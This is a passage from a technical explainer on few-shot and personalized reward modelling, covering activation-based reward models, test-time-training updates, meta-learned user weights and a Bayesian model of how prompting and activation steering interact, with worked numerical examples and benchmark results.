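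A head's activations can also be used without editing them. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024) used unedited activations from selected heads to classify inputs. They named these activations sparse attention vectors.

Suppose the editor has 20 summaries that meet the standard and 20 that don't. For each head, the method averages the activations at the last token separately for the two groups. It then compares a new summary's activation $h$ with each group's average $\mu_c$ by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

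$$s(c) = \frac{h \cdot \mu_c}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

Each head votes for the group with the higher similarity. The method tests every head on the labeled examples, keeps the 20 most accurate, and takes a majority vote. If 13 of the 20 vote that a new summary meets the standard, the 65% vote share could serve as a rough score.

This method depends directly on the labels. Reversing all of them swaps the two averages in every head, which reverses every vote. Each head still makes the same number of mistakes on the relabeled examples, so the selection of heads stays the same.

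With LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this method classified requests as safe or unsafe with 94.3% accuracy. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, reached 90.0%. Four examples in the prompt gave 35.0%, and inserting averages with the method of Huang and colleagues gave 32.9%. Guessing should give about 50% if the two labels are equally common, so these low scores suggest that the model had trouble answering in the required form. A classifier based on activations avoids that problem because the model doesn't have to produce an answer. Still, the test shows that activations can contain a distinction even when inserting averages doesn't improve the model's answers.

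### Activation RM, step by step

Activation RM goes back to inserting averages, but it uses them to produce a reward. The team behind it overlaps with those of Huang and Mitra. For the editor, the procedure starts by putting each judged summary into a fixed template:

```
Input: [article]
Response: [summary]
Does this response meet the standard for brevity?
```

A second template shows two responses and asks which is better. Next, the user runs the model on each example and records the output of every attention head at the last token of the input. The template has no place for the label. In the method of Huang and colleagues, each prompt also contains several solved examples, so the correct answers affect the activations. The code printed in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* can optionally add solved examples in the same way.

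The third step is to average each head's output over the $n$ examples:

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_l(p_i, r_i, y_i)$$

where $z_l$ is the output of head $l$ for prompt $p_i$, response $r_i$ and label $y_i$. Sparse attention vectors need one average per label, but Activation RM has a single average per head, which mixes responses that meet the criterion with responses that don't.

The fourth step is to choose the heads that will receive their averages. Todd and colleagues tested heads one at a time, which can miss heads that help only in combination. But trying every combination is impossible, because a model with 512 heads has $2^{512}$ of them. Activation RM adapts a search method that Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, developed for an image model. Each head has a switch $\alpha_l$, which is 1 if the head receives its average and 0 if it doesn't.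 The switch is a Bernoulli variable, or weighted coin toss, and is 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta_l)$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and the search adjusts $\theta_l$. At each step, it samples several settings of all the switches and measures how badly the edited model does on labeled examples. It then uses REINFORCE, an algorithm for learning from trial and error, to make the better settings more likely. The gradient for one head is

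$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\alpha)\,(\alpha_l - \sigma(\theta_l))\big]$$

where $\ell(\alpha)$ is the loss with the sampled switches and $L$ is its expected value. Moving $\theta_l$ against this gradient raises the head's probability if the loss tends to be lower when the head receives its average. Activation RM takes 600 such steps. Another method for vision-language models, in *Where and What Matters* (2025), uses sensitivity to decide where to insert its vectors.

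To score a new response $r$, the user inserts the averages at the selected heads, $\lambda$, and asks the written question. The reward is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

$$s(r \mid p) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid p, r, \text{question}, \lambda, \mu)$$

### An example with two heads

Suppose the model has only two heads, each of which outputs a single number. Head 1 represents the standard to apply: a positive value favors brevity and a negative value favors detail. Head 2 represents the response and is positive for a short summary. Later layers multiply the two and compute

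$$P(\text{"Yes"}) = \sigma(5\,h_1 h_2)$$

The editor has judged that summaries A and C meet the standard and B doesn't. When the prompt includes solved examples, head 1 outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for A, B and C, averaging 0.8. Head 2 outputs 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, averaging 0.1. Without the solved examples, head 2 outputs the same values, but head 1 outputs −0.1 for all three summaries because this model has a slight bias toward detail.

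The table gives the probability of "Yes" for each choice of heads. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the three summaries.

| Heads given their average | A (correct: Yes) | B (correct: No) | C (correct: Yes) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 55% | 48% | 0.79 |
| Head 1 | 88% | 17% | 69% | 0.23 |
| Head 2 | 49% | 49% | 49% | 0.70 |
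| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.65 |

Editing head 1 corrects the ranking. Editing head 2 makes all three scores the same, because it overwrites the only information about which summary the model is reading. An inserted average is identical for every response, so it can change the ranking only by changing how the rest of the network processes each one.

If each head starts with a 27% chance of selection, as in the search by Hojel and colleagues, the average loss is 0.34 when head 1 receives its average and 0.77 when it doesn't. For head 2, the average loss is 0.69 when it receives its average and 0.64 when it doesn't. REINFORCE will therefore make head 1 more likely to receive its average and head 2 less likely. A real model has hundreds of heads, and few of them are likely to have roles this distinct.

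### What "no training" means

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes its method as needing no additional training, meaning that the model's weights don't change. Removing the edit therefore restores the original model exactly, and many users can share one copy of the model, each with a different edit.

Editing activations also avoids some of the side effects of fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL on VizWiz, its accuracy there rose from 35.2% to 62.0%, well above the 45.6% they got with an edit. But its accuracy on the outside-knowledge questions fell from 58.6% to 25.1%.

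Head selection is still an optimization on labeled examples, and it may take more computation than light fine-tuning. Hojel and colleagues ran their image model 320 times per step, or 192,000 times over 600 steps. The fine-tuned baseline in the Activation RM paper processed 130 examples three times each, for a total of 390 training runs. Each of these takes more computation than a plain run because it also requires gradients for the added weights. The comparison is rough, since the image model and the judge differ in size and Activation RM may use fewer runs per step.

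The search can also overfit, because its hundreds of switches give it many ways to match a small set of labels by chance. Hojel and colleagues checked their result on held-out data every 50 steps and kept the best version, but the editor with four pairs has almost nothing to hold out. The Activation RM paper's test of sample size goes no lower than 12 examples.

A possible workaround is to choose the heads using a similar criterion that has many labels, and to use the editor's own examples only for the averages. Huang and colleagues tried something like this with VILA-1.5-8B. With heads selected on VizWiz, the model scored 38.3% on the outside-knowledge questions, compared with 36.5% with eight examples in the prompt and 40.6% with heads chosen for that task. Nobody seems to have tried this with a reward model.

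### Can an edit resist shallow cues?

The Activation RM paper gives two reasons to expect its method to help against reward hacking. The first is speed. If developers find that a scorer rewards padding, they can add a few examples in which the padded answer loses and compute a new edit. But a prompted judge can use the same examples just as quickly.

The second reason is specific to activations. The paper suggests that steering may change how the model represents the criterion, beyond making certain output tokens more likely, and that this could make it harder for the model to rely on "shallow hacks". It cites research that, on its reading, suggests a model's internal state may reflect a more accurate understanding than its final answer. PreferenceHack, the team's own benchmark of misleading answers, doesn't test this hypothesis directly, because the examples used to make each edit already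 show the misleading feature losing.

One reason for doubt is that averaging reduces the effect of whatever varies randomly between examples but preserves whatever they have in common. The average of the editor's four pairs may therefore represent plain prose as well as brevity, and the edit could favor plain prose just as a prompt could.

Averaging should do better against random errors. The July 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* adds the claim that the method is robust to noisy examples. One mislabeled example out of 130 contributes less than 1% of the average, while one out of four contributes a quarter. But a systematic error, such as an assistant mislabeling every summary that has bullet points, won't average out no matter how many examples there are.

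### Changing a reward model that already exists

Activation RM starts with a general language model and gives it a criterion. A developer who already has a trained reward model may only want to remove a bias from it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* by editing individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a layer's activations. They specify unwanted attributes in advance, such as length, find the neurons whose values correlate strongly with them, and suppress those neurons when the model scores an answer.

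The method edits less than 2% of a model's neurons. On reward model benchmarks, it made scores less sensitive to several kinds of bias without lowering performance elsewhere. When edited scorers with 2 and 7 billion parameters labeled preferences for training other models, the resulting models performed about as well on two tests of chatbot quality as models trained with a leading 70-billion-parameter scorer. Most of the neurons that carried the biases were in early layers, which suggests that the scorers detect features like length before doing much of their evaluation of an answer.

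An edit like this removes something from a scorer and doesn't add the standard the editor wants, but it could still be a useful complement to demonstrations in the prompt. If the editor noticed that all four winners are in prose, they could suppress the neurons that respond to bullet points. Someone has to notice the coincidence first, because the method removes only biases that someone has identified.

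Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, also build a reward model from activations, but they read the activations without editing them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. For each feature $j$, they compare how often it is active in preferred and rejected answers:

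$$\nabla_j = \mu^j_w - \mu^j_l$$

A feature that is active in 70% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.5. The method keeps the 128 features most typical of preferred answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original activations, and the method measures how far a new answer's activations point in each direction. These 256 numbers go into a small network that outputs a score for the answer. The network is trained to score preferred answers at least a fixed margin above rejected ones.

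The small network has about 130,000 weights, while the four reward models it was compared with each trained between 39 and 108 million. With Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model, SparseRM was the most accurate of the five on a test of truthfulness and beat most of the others on two tests of safety. SparseRM had about 1,000 labeled examples for each test, so the results don't show whether the method would work with only four. It also requires a sparse autoencoder for the underlying model. Training one is a large project, and Liu, Li and colleagues used autoencoders that others had published.

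### Weights, breadth and longer conversations

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models. The Activation RM paper lists this as its first limitation. However, the judge doesn't have to be the same model as the system it evaluates. The editor can change an open model's activations and use that model to score summaries from a closed one, though a good edit may not make up for starting with a weaker judge.

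The second limitation is that a few examples may not cover a broad criterion. The paper argues that a few examples can show what counts as a safe answer, but that a few math problems cover little of math, which includes geometry, number theory and much else. According to the paper, this probably affects all few-shot methods. A user could split a broad criterion into narrower ones and store a separate edit for each, which takes up little space, but would then need examples for every part and a way to choose the right edit for each answer.

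Theory suggests another reason why a single edit may struggle with breadth. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the originals. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, let the columns of $X$ be the example inputs, the columns of $Y$ their outputs, and $\beta$ the weights of the blend. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then proportional to

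$$(Y\beta)\,(X\beta)^{\top} x$$

The second factor times $x$ is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, $Y\beta$. Prompts with many demonstrations don't have this restriction. Dong and colleagues designed tasks that no predictor of this form can solve, and found that task vectors fail on them in real language models too.

A reward is one number, so one output direction is enough, but the restriction on the input side could still matter. The second factor weighs the features of every response in the same way, while an editor may want brief summaries of news stories and thorough summaries of court rulings. A real transformer has nonlinear layers that might handle a rule that varies with the type of document, and Activation RM inserts averages at many heads, so the theorem doesn't establish whether Activation RM's edits can represent such a rule. Dong and colleagues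 found that inserting several vectors into a prompt that also contains examples gave consistent gains over the standard method.

A model may also store a task in a form that is hard to extract. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as linear regression. Task vectors appeared, and in one experiment they reduced squared error from about 1.2, the level of guessing, to about 0.25. But they were often weak and mixed with information about the particular question, and in deeper models the task seemed to be spread over several layers. The researchers fixed this by training the models to store the task at a chosen place. Anyone using a finished model would have to train it further to do the same.

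The last limitation listed in the Activation RM paper is that the work covers only single-turn interactions. According to the paper, longer contexts and multi-turn conversations may need further research on how an edit's effect spreads through a long sequence. In principle, a user could put a whole conversation into the template as the input and score only the final reply, but the averages would still come from short examples and might not suit a head processing the end of a long exchange.

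## The case for writing the examples into temporary weights

A model processes a preference label in a prompt like any other text. It has to connect "Preferred: A" with the right summary, find what sets that summary apart and apply this to a new pair, but prompting doesn't guarantee that it will. Activation RM uses the labels to choose attention heads, but the average activations it inserts mix good responses with bad ones. With fast weights, a fixed rule can change the weights in opposite directions for preferred and rejected responses, so the label has to affect the update.

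Wang and colleagues argue for such a rule in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, after finding that reversing the labels in a prompt usually left a scorer's predictions unchanged. Their method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), dates from September 2026.

### Where the update goes and what it stores

In test-time training, each update to the fast weights links a key to a value, both of them lists of numbers, so that a later input with a similar key produces something close to that value. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, showed that a transformer needs no new layers for this, because its feed-forward blocks can hold the fast weights. A typical block computes

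$$k = \rho(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h), \qquad o = W_{\text{down}}k$$

where $h$ is the block's input at one position, $\rho$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Feng and colleagues freeze the first two matrices and update the third, $W_{\text{down}}$, with the intermediate activations $k$ as keys. Their values come from upcoming tokens, which helps a model predict text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the choice of target as the main open design question for such methods, now that the location and form of the update are largely settled.

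P-TTT uses the same matrix but stores preferences in it. For each of a user's past pairs, the model processes the chosen and rejected answers separately after their shared prompt. P-TTT records $k$ at the last token of each answer, giving a key $k^+$ for the chosen answer and $k^-$ for the rejected one. Because $k$ at the last token can depend on everything before it, each key reflects the prompt and the whole answer.

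The value comes from the reward head, the linear layer that turns the final activations into a score. Its weight vector $v_r$ gives the direction in which activations raise the score. A learned matrix converts $v_r$ into a value $v$, and P-TTT links the chosen answer to $+v$ and the rejected answer to $-v$. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \langle Wk^-, v\rangle - \langle Wk^+, v\rangle$$

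where the angle brackets denote a dot product. One step of gradient descent changes the matrix to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, 0.5 in the experiments. This formula needs only numbers that the model has already computed, so P-TTT avoids backpropagation, the expensive backward pass of ordinary training. The examples can then leave the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, it uses the updated matrix only at the answer's last token and the shared weights everywhere else. Wang and colleagues add fast weights every six layers.

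### One update by hand

Suppose a key has two entries, the first for brevity and the second for plain prose. Let $v_r$ and $v$ both be (1, 1), and let the shared matrix $W_0$ simply halve each entry. The editor prefers a summary with key (0.9, 0.8) to one with key (0.1, 0.2). The difference is (0.8, 0.6), so the update adds

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.3\\0.4 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

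If the editor had preferred the other summary, the difference would be (−0.8, −0.6) and every entry of the update would have the opposite sign. The table shows how each version of the update affects a new pair.

| New summary | Key | Score before | Score after | Score after, label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words, bullet points | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 120 words, prose | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 | 1.16 | −0.16 |
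| Difference | | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 |

The paper's first theorem shows that, in general, reversing every label produces an equal and opposite change in the gap between any two answers' scores. The same answer can still score higher either way. For example, if the bullet points had started 0.30 ahead, they would have finished 0.42 ahead with the true label and 0.18 ahead with the reversed one.

The proof covers a single transformer block. In a full model, an update in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which respond nonlinearly, so the two changes need not mirror each other exactly. Whether the symmetry still holds approximately is an empirical question.

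The example also shows that the rule doesn't identify which difference between the summaries mattered. The update rewards prose as well as brevity, because the winning summary had more of both. If the long summary's key had been (0.3, 0.9), the update would have raised both summaries' scores by 0.78 and given the shorter summary no advantage. Subtracting the keys does remove whatever the two answers have in common, such as the topic of the article.

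Under a second theorem, a new answer gains score if it matches one the user chose and loses score if it matches one the user rejected. The theorem assumes that the effects of the other stored answers cancel out. In the example, the 60-word summary gains 0.89 from its similarity to the chosen summary and loses 0.11 from its similarity to the rejected one, so the assumption is only slightly wrong. But two summaries of the same article could have much more similar keys, and the loss could then offset most of the gain.

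### Why the model needs training first

An off-the-shelf reward model isn't trained to use these updates, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in their models on thousands of cases from many simulated users. In each case, the model made its updates from four of the user's pairs and then predicted the user's choice in another pair. The training minimized the usual Bradley–Terry loss on that prediction. The developer therefore needs a large collection of other people's preferences before the model can learn from a new user's four examples.

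This training also affects what the update does. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained three models with the sign of every test-time update reversed, so each update made the stored link worse. An image classifier reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% with normal updates, and a language model predicted text slightly better than before. The other weights had adapted to the reversed sign. Liu and colleagues conclude that these updates are better understood as a form of attention than as learning.

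P-TTT has the same structure. After updates from $m$ pairs, the output for a new key $k$ is

$$W_u k = W_0 k + \eta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}(k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k\right] v$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much more the new answer resembles the chosen answers than the rejected ones. Each adapted layer therefore adds the same vector $v$ for every user, scaled by an amount that depends on the user and the answer. P-TTT works much like a steering vector whose strength varies from answer to answer, whereas Activation RM inserts the same averages for every answer.

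The labels still set the signs in the sum, so reversing all the labels reverses the sign of the bracketed sum. But the matrix that produces $v$ is learned, and training on other users determines whether adding $v$ raises or lowers the score.

At least for a single block, the formula makes the order of the pairs irrelevant, which removes one weakness of prompts, and reduces a user's whole history to one list of numbers per adapted layer. With 5,000 intermediate activations, that list takes up 10 kilobytes, about as much as an activation edit.

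Demonstrations in a prompt can be described as a weight update too. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a transformer block gives the same output if one removes the context and makes a particular change to its feed-forward weights. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $\delta$ the change that the context causes in it. The smallest such change to a weight matrix $W$ is

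$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Like P-TTT's update, this one is a single column of numbers times a single row. The model never computes it, and it differs for each token. Its content depends on how the attention heads have learned to treat words like "Preferred". The case for P-TTT therefore has to rest on its formula, which gives the label a fixed role, rather than on weights being a better place for information than a prompt.

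### Accuracy and speed

Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT on three sets of simulated users. UF-P-2 uses existing ratings to simulate two types of user, one that always prefers the more helpful answer and one that prefers the more honest answer. UF-P-4 adds users who care about following instructions and users who care about truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mix of ten reward models. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B as the underlying models.

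| Method | Qwen: UF-P-2 | Qwen: UF-P-4 | Qwen: PersonalLLM | Llama: UF-P-2 | Llama: UF-P-4 | Llama: PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 | 49.92 | 58.47 | 49.97 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 | 51.88 | 60.08 | 56.02 |
| In-Place TTT | 50.32 | 52.73 | 50.07 | 50.28 | 52.77 | 49.52 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 | 70.71 | 62.29 | 57.40 |
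| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 | 74.48 | 64.60 | 62.50 |

P-TTT leads in every column, by 2.3 to 5.9 points over the next-best method. Four other methods, which summarize a user's history in words or compress it into an embedding, scored lower than demonstrations in the prompt. The lead on UF-P-2 is large enough to take seriously. The smallest lead, on UF-P-4 with Llama, is less certain because the test has 1,660 cases and the sampling error on a single score is about 1.2 points.

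The explicit preference rule matters to the method's accuracy. Replacing it with Feng and colleagues' next-token objective lowered Qwen's accuracy on UF-P-2 from 75.40% to 50.12%, no better than its accuracy without user information. Keeping the rule but updating and applying the weights at every token lowered accuracy to 59.50% on UF-P-2 and 50.24% on UF-P-4. Leaving the examples in the prompt as well as writing them into the weights changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on all three datasets.

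P-TTT took between 2.4 and 4.7 seconds to score a batch of 32 cases, which made it 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as putting the demonstrations in the prompt and 6.2 to 9.7 times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each case. The second comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the researchers reset and retuned the model for every case, even when two cases came from the same user. An editor who scores hundreds of summaries could tune once and reuse the result.

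### Fine-tuning and learned starting points

The simplest way to put a user's preferences into weights is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains an existing reward model further on the user's own pairs to lower the Bradley–Terry loss. With only four pairs, the model could easily overfit. Wang and colleagues timed this method with three training steps per case but did not report its accuracy. The LoRA baseline in the Activation RM paper also tests fine-tuning on little data, though it uses 130 examples.

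Meta Reward Modeling reduces the risk by letting the examples change very little. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared scoring functions $\phi_k$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

They use only two functions, so a new user's examples need to determine only two numbers. If one function favored brevity and the other thoroughness, the editor's pairs would shift weight from the second to the first. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* uses the same kind of sum and fits it to a user from about ten responses.

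What distinguishes Meta Reward Modeling is its starting point $w_0$. For each training user, the method takes one step from $w_0$ using 10% of that person's pairs and measures the loss on the other 90%. It then adjusts both $w_0$ and the shared functions to make the loss after the step as low as possible, with extra emphasis on users it predicts badly. A new user's weights are

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

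where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss on that user's examples. Training thus looks for the point from which one small step helps most, which may differ from the best weights for an average user.

Meta Reward Modeling takes its step on the Bradley–Terry loss, so a label to which the model assigned a low probability changes the weights more. P-TTT's step is the same size whatever that probability was. If the editor supplies three pairs that the model already ranks correctly and one that it ranks incorrectly, the fourth has relatively more influence on Meta Reward Modeling's step.

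In their own tests, Cai and colleagues used real people's choices from PRISM, a collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots, with 1,287 users and about six conversations each. Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for a single model shared by everyone, and newer embeddings raised its accuracy to 65.3%. When the researchers fitted each user's weights separately, without the learned starting point, accuracy dropped to 63.1%. This is the clearest sign of overfitting in these experiments, because the personalized scorer did worse than one that ignored individual differences.

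*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other data. For new users choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.8% and the shared model 64.3%. For new users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, Meta Reward Modeling scored 77.2% with 12 labels per person, slightly below the shared model's 78.1%. The paper's own method reached 81.0% by estimating which answers in a large unlabeled pool each user would like and training on the high-confidence estimates. Unlabeled summaries are easy to generate, so the editor could try this too.

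### Small models and simulated users

The main weakness of the evidence for P-TTT is that it comes from models with half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than anyone would choose as a judge in late 2026. The prompt baseline also shows signs of ordinary overfitting, since Qwen with demonstrations reached 97.06% on its UF-P-2 training cases but 53.33% on new ones. A larger model might learn to use the same demonstrations without memorizing the training cases. ICRM, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, improved as Hong and colleagues gave it more demonstrations.

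Specialized training can also reduce a model's general skill. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with five personalization methods, which scored 48.8% to 67.6% on their benchmark of individual preferences. A standard reward model built on the same Llama model scored 66.6% to 71.9% without information about the user. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the methods to it.

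The simulated users make the task narrower than it sounds. UF-P-2 has the same two types of user in training and testing, so the model only has to tell from four examples which type a user is. The examples also come from a pool of 100 pairs, so a model could learn what each pair indicates about the user. PersonalLLM includes 20 users who weren't in training, but the reported accuracy combines them with the 100 who were.

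Scores depend as much on how the test is built as on the method. Xu and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, but with features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the shared model scored 89.0% for new users and Meta Reward Modeling 92.0%. In the P-TTT experiments, those methods scored 49% and 58% with Qwen. The shared model's near-chance score suggests that judging general quality didn't help on that test, which favors any method that can identify the user.

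Personalizing for real people has been harder. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a shared direction and a personal deviation. On PRISM and Community Alignment, another collection of human choices, the personal part gave no reliable improvement. They then froze the shared part and fitted deviations for 60 new users from Community Alignment. With five pairs each, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.6% for the shared direction alone. The difference is about as large as its variation between runs, but even 50 pairs per user produced no gain.

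Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user weights over shared scoring functions. The code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a scorer could identify the chosen answer by punctuation alone. Correcting the formatting cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Their method could find personal preferences when the data clearly contained them. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data by altering the embeddings, accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%. The null results therefore apply to preferences that are weak, inconsistent or hard to express as a direction in those embeddings. The preferences of an editor who applies one narrow standard to every summary may be closer to the planted ones than to those of a PRISM volunteer talking about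 politics and religion. Nobody has yet tested P-TTT on either kind of person.

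## The view that prompting and steering are two controls on the same belief

Demonstrations are added to a model's prompt, while steering edits its internal activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that both change the same quantity, the model's belief in a concept. This belief is a probability that the researchers infer from the model's answers. Demonstrations add evidence for the concept, and steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence.

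If this view is right, a user can predict how much stronger the steering must be to replace a given number of examples. The editor could then use a steering vector to make up for having so few pairs.

### Deriving the equation

Let $c$ be a concept, such as "the editor wants brief summaries", let $c'$ be its absence, and let $x$ be the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the concept given the demonstrations are

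$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\times\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is how much more probable the demonstrations are if the concept holds than if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log o(c\mid x) = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and the logistic function converts any other value back into a probability.

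For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that every label that conflicts with a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. In their experiments all the labels fit $c$ and conflict with $c'$, so the evidence for $c$ would grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations, $N$. But language models gain less from each further example, and earlier work described this slowdown with a power law. The researchers therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, which makes the term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. Here $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly their value falls.

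For the steering term, they assume that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations, and that a logistic classifier could read the belief from how far the activations extend in that direction. Adding the direction's vector with strength $m$ then raises the log odds by a fixed amount, $a\cdot m$, whatever the input. A change in the prior odds would do the same. The final model is

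$$\log o(c\mid x) = a\cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the log prior odds without steering. No term multiplies $m$ by $N$, so the two effects simply add. Setting the left side to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the concept passes even odds:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### Nine demonstrations or one

Suppose a concept has a prior probability of 5%, so its odds are 1 to 19 and its log odds are about −2.9. Suppose also that $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so evidence grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations. The table gives the probability of the concept with and without steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

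| Demonstrations | No steering | Steering shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 28% |
| 1 | 13% | 51% |
| 4 | 28% | 74% |
| 9 | 51% | 89% |
| 16 | 74% | 96% |
| 25 | 89% | 98% |

Without steering, the concept needs nine demonstrations to pass even odds. A steering shift of +2 reduces that number to one, and a shift of −2 raises it to 25. The effect is this large because each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. If evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, the same +2 shift would only reduce the requirement from three to one.

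The shift is constant in log odds but not in probability. It adds 38 percentage points with one demonstration and less than 10 with 25 demonstrations. A model well below even odds may therefore respond little to either control and then change its behavior abruptly after a small increase in one of them.

### The test on personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism, which chat models normally avoid. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not have helped.

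To build the steering vector, the researchers averaged activations over answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They added the result at the single layer where it worked best. They tested 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10, and used 29 of them to fit the equation. They combined each strength with 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and averaged the model's probability of the matching answer over 100 random sets of demonstrations for each combination. For each persona and model, they fitted the equation's four parameters to the 725 averages from those 29 strengths.

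Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98 on average for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.96 in a different task, where the demonstrations swapped around the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences about finance and the model had to adopt the new labeling. On personas, the correlation was 0.98 for a model with 70 billion parameters, although it needed only a few demonstrations to adopt one.

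These correlations are easier to achieve than they sound, because the probabilities follow smooth curves from near 0 to near 1, most of the omitted strengths were close to fitted ones, and a correlation doesn't detect a constant error. Predicting the crossover points, where behavior switches from one answer to the other, is harder. The correlation for these points was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

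### Where the equation fails

In the experiments, very strong steering moved the probability toward 50%, or chance, even when the prompt contained many demonstrations. The equation instead predicts that strong enough steering can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100%. In Llama, the predicted pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. The researchers suggest that large vectors push the activations out of the region where the model represents the concept linearly. A user has to find the limit by testing, because the equation doesn't give it.

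Steering also had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. For concepts that models already favor, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. The equation describes averages over many sets of demonstrations, so it may poorly predict the effect of a single set of four pairs.

Another result raises doubts about methods that compute vectors from prompts with several solved examples. Bigelow and colleagues compared such vectors with ones computed from a single question and answer, after scaling all of them to the same magnitude. The vectors from longer prompts had a weaker effect, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

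### Equal answers can hide different states

Even under the equation, two models with equal odds can respond differently to new examples. In the table, nine demonstrations without steering and one with steering both give 51%. Seven more demonstrations raise the unsteered model to 74% and the steered model to 87%, because each added demonstration contributes more evidence when the model has seen fewer of them.

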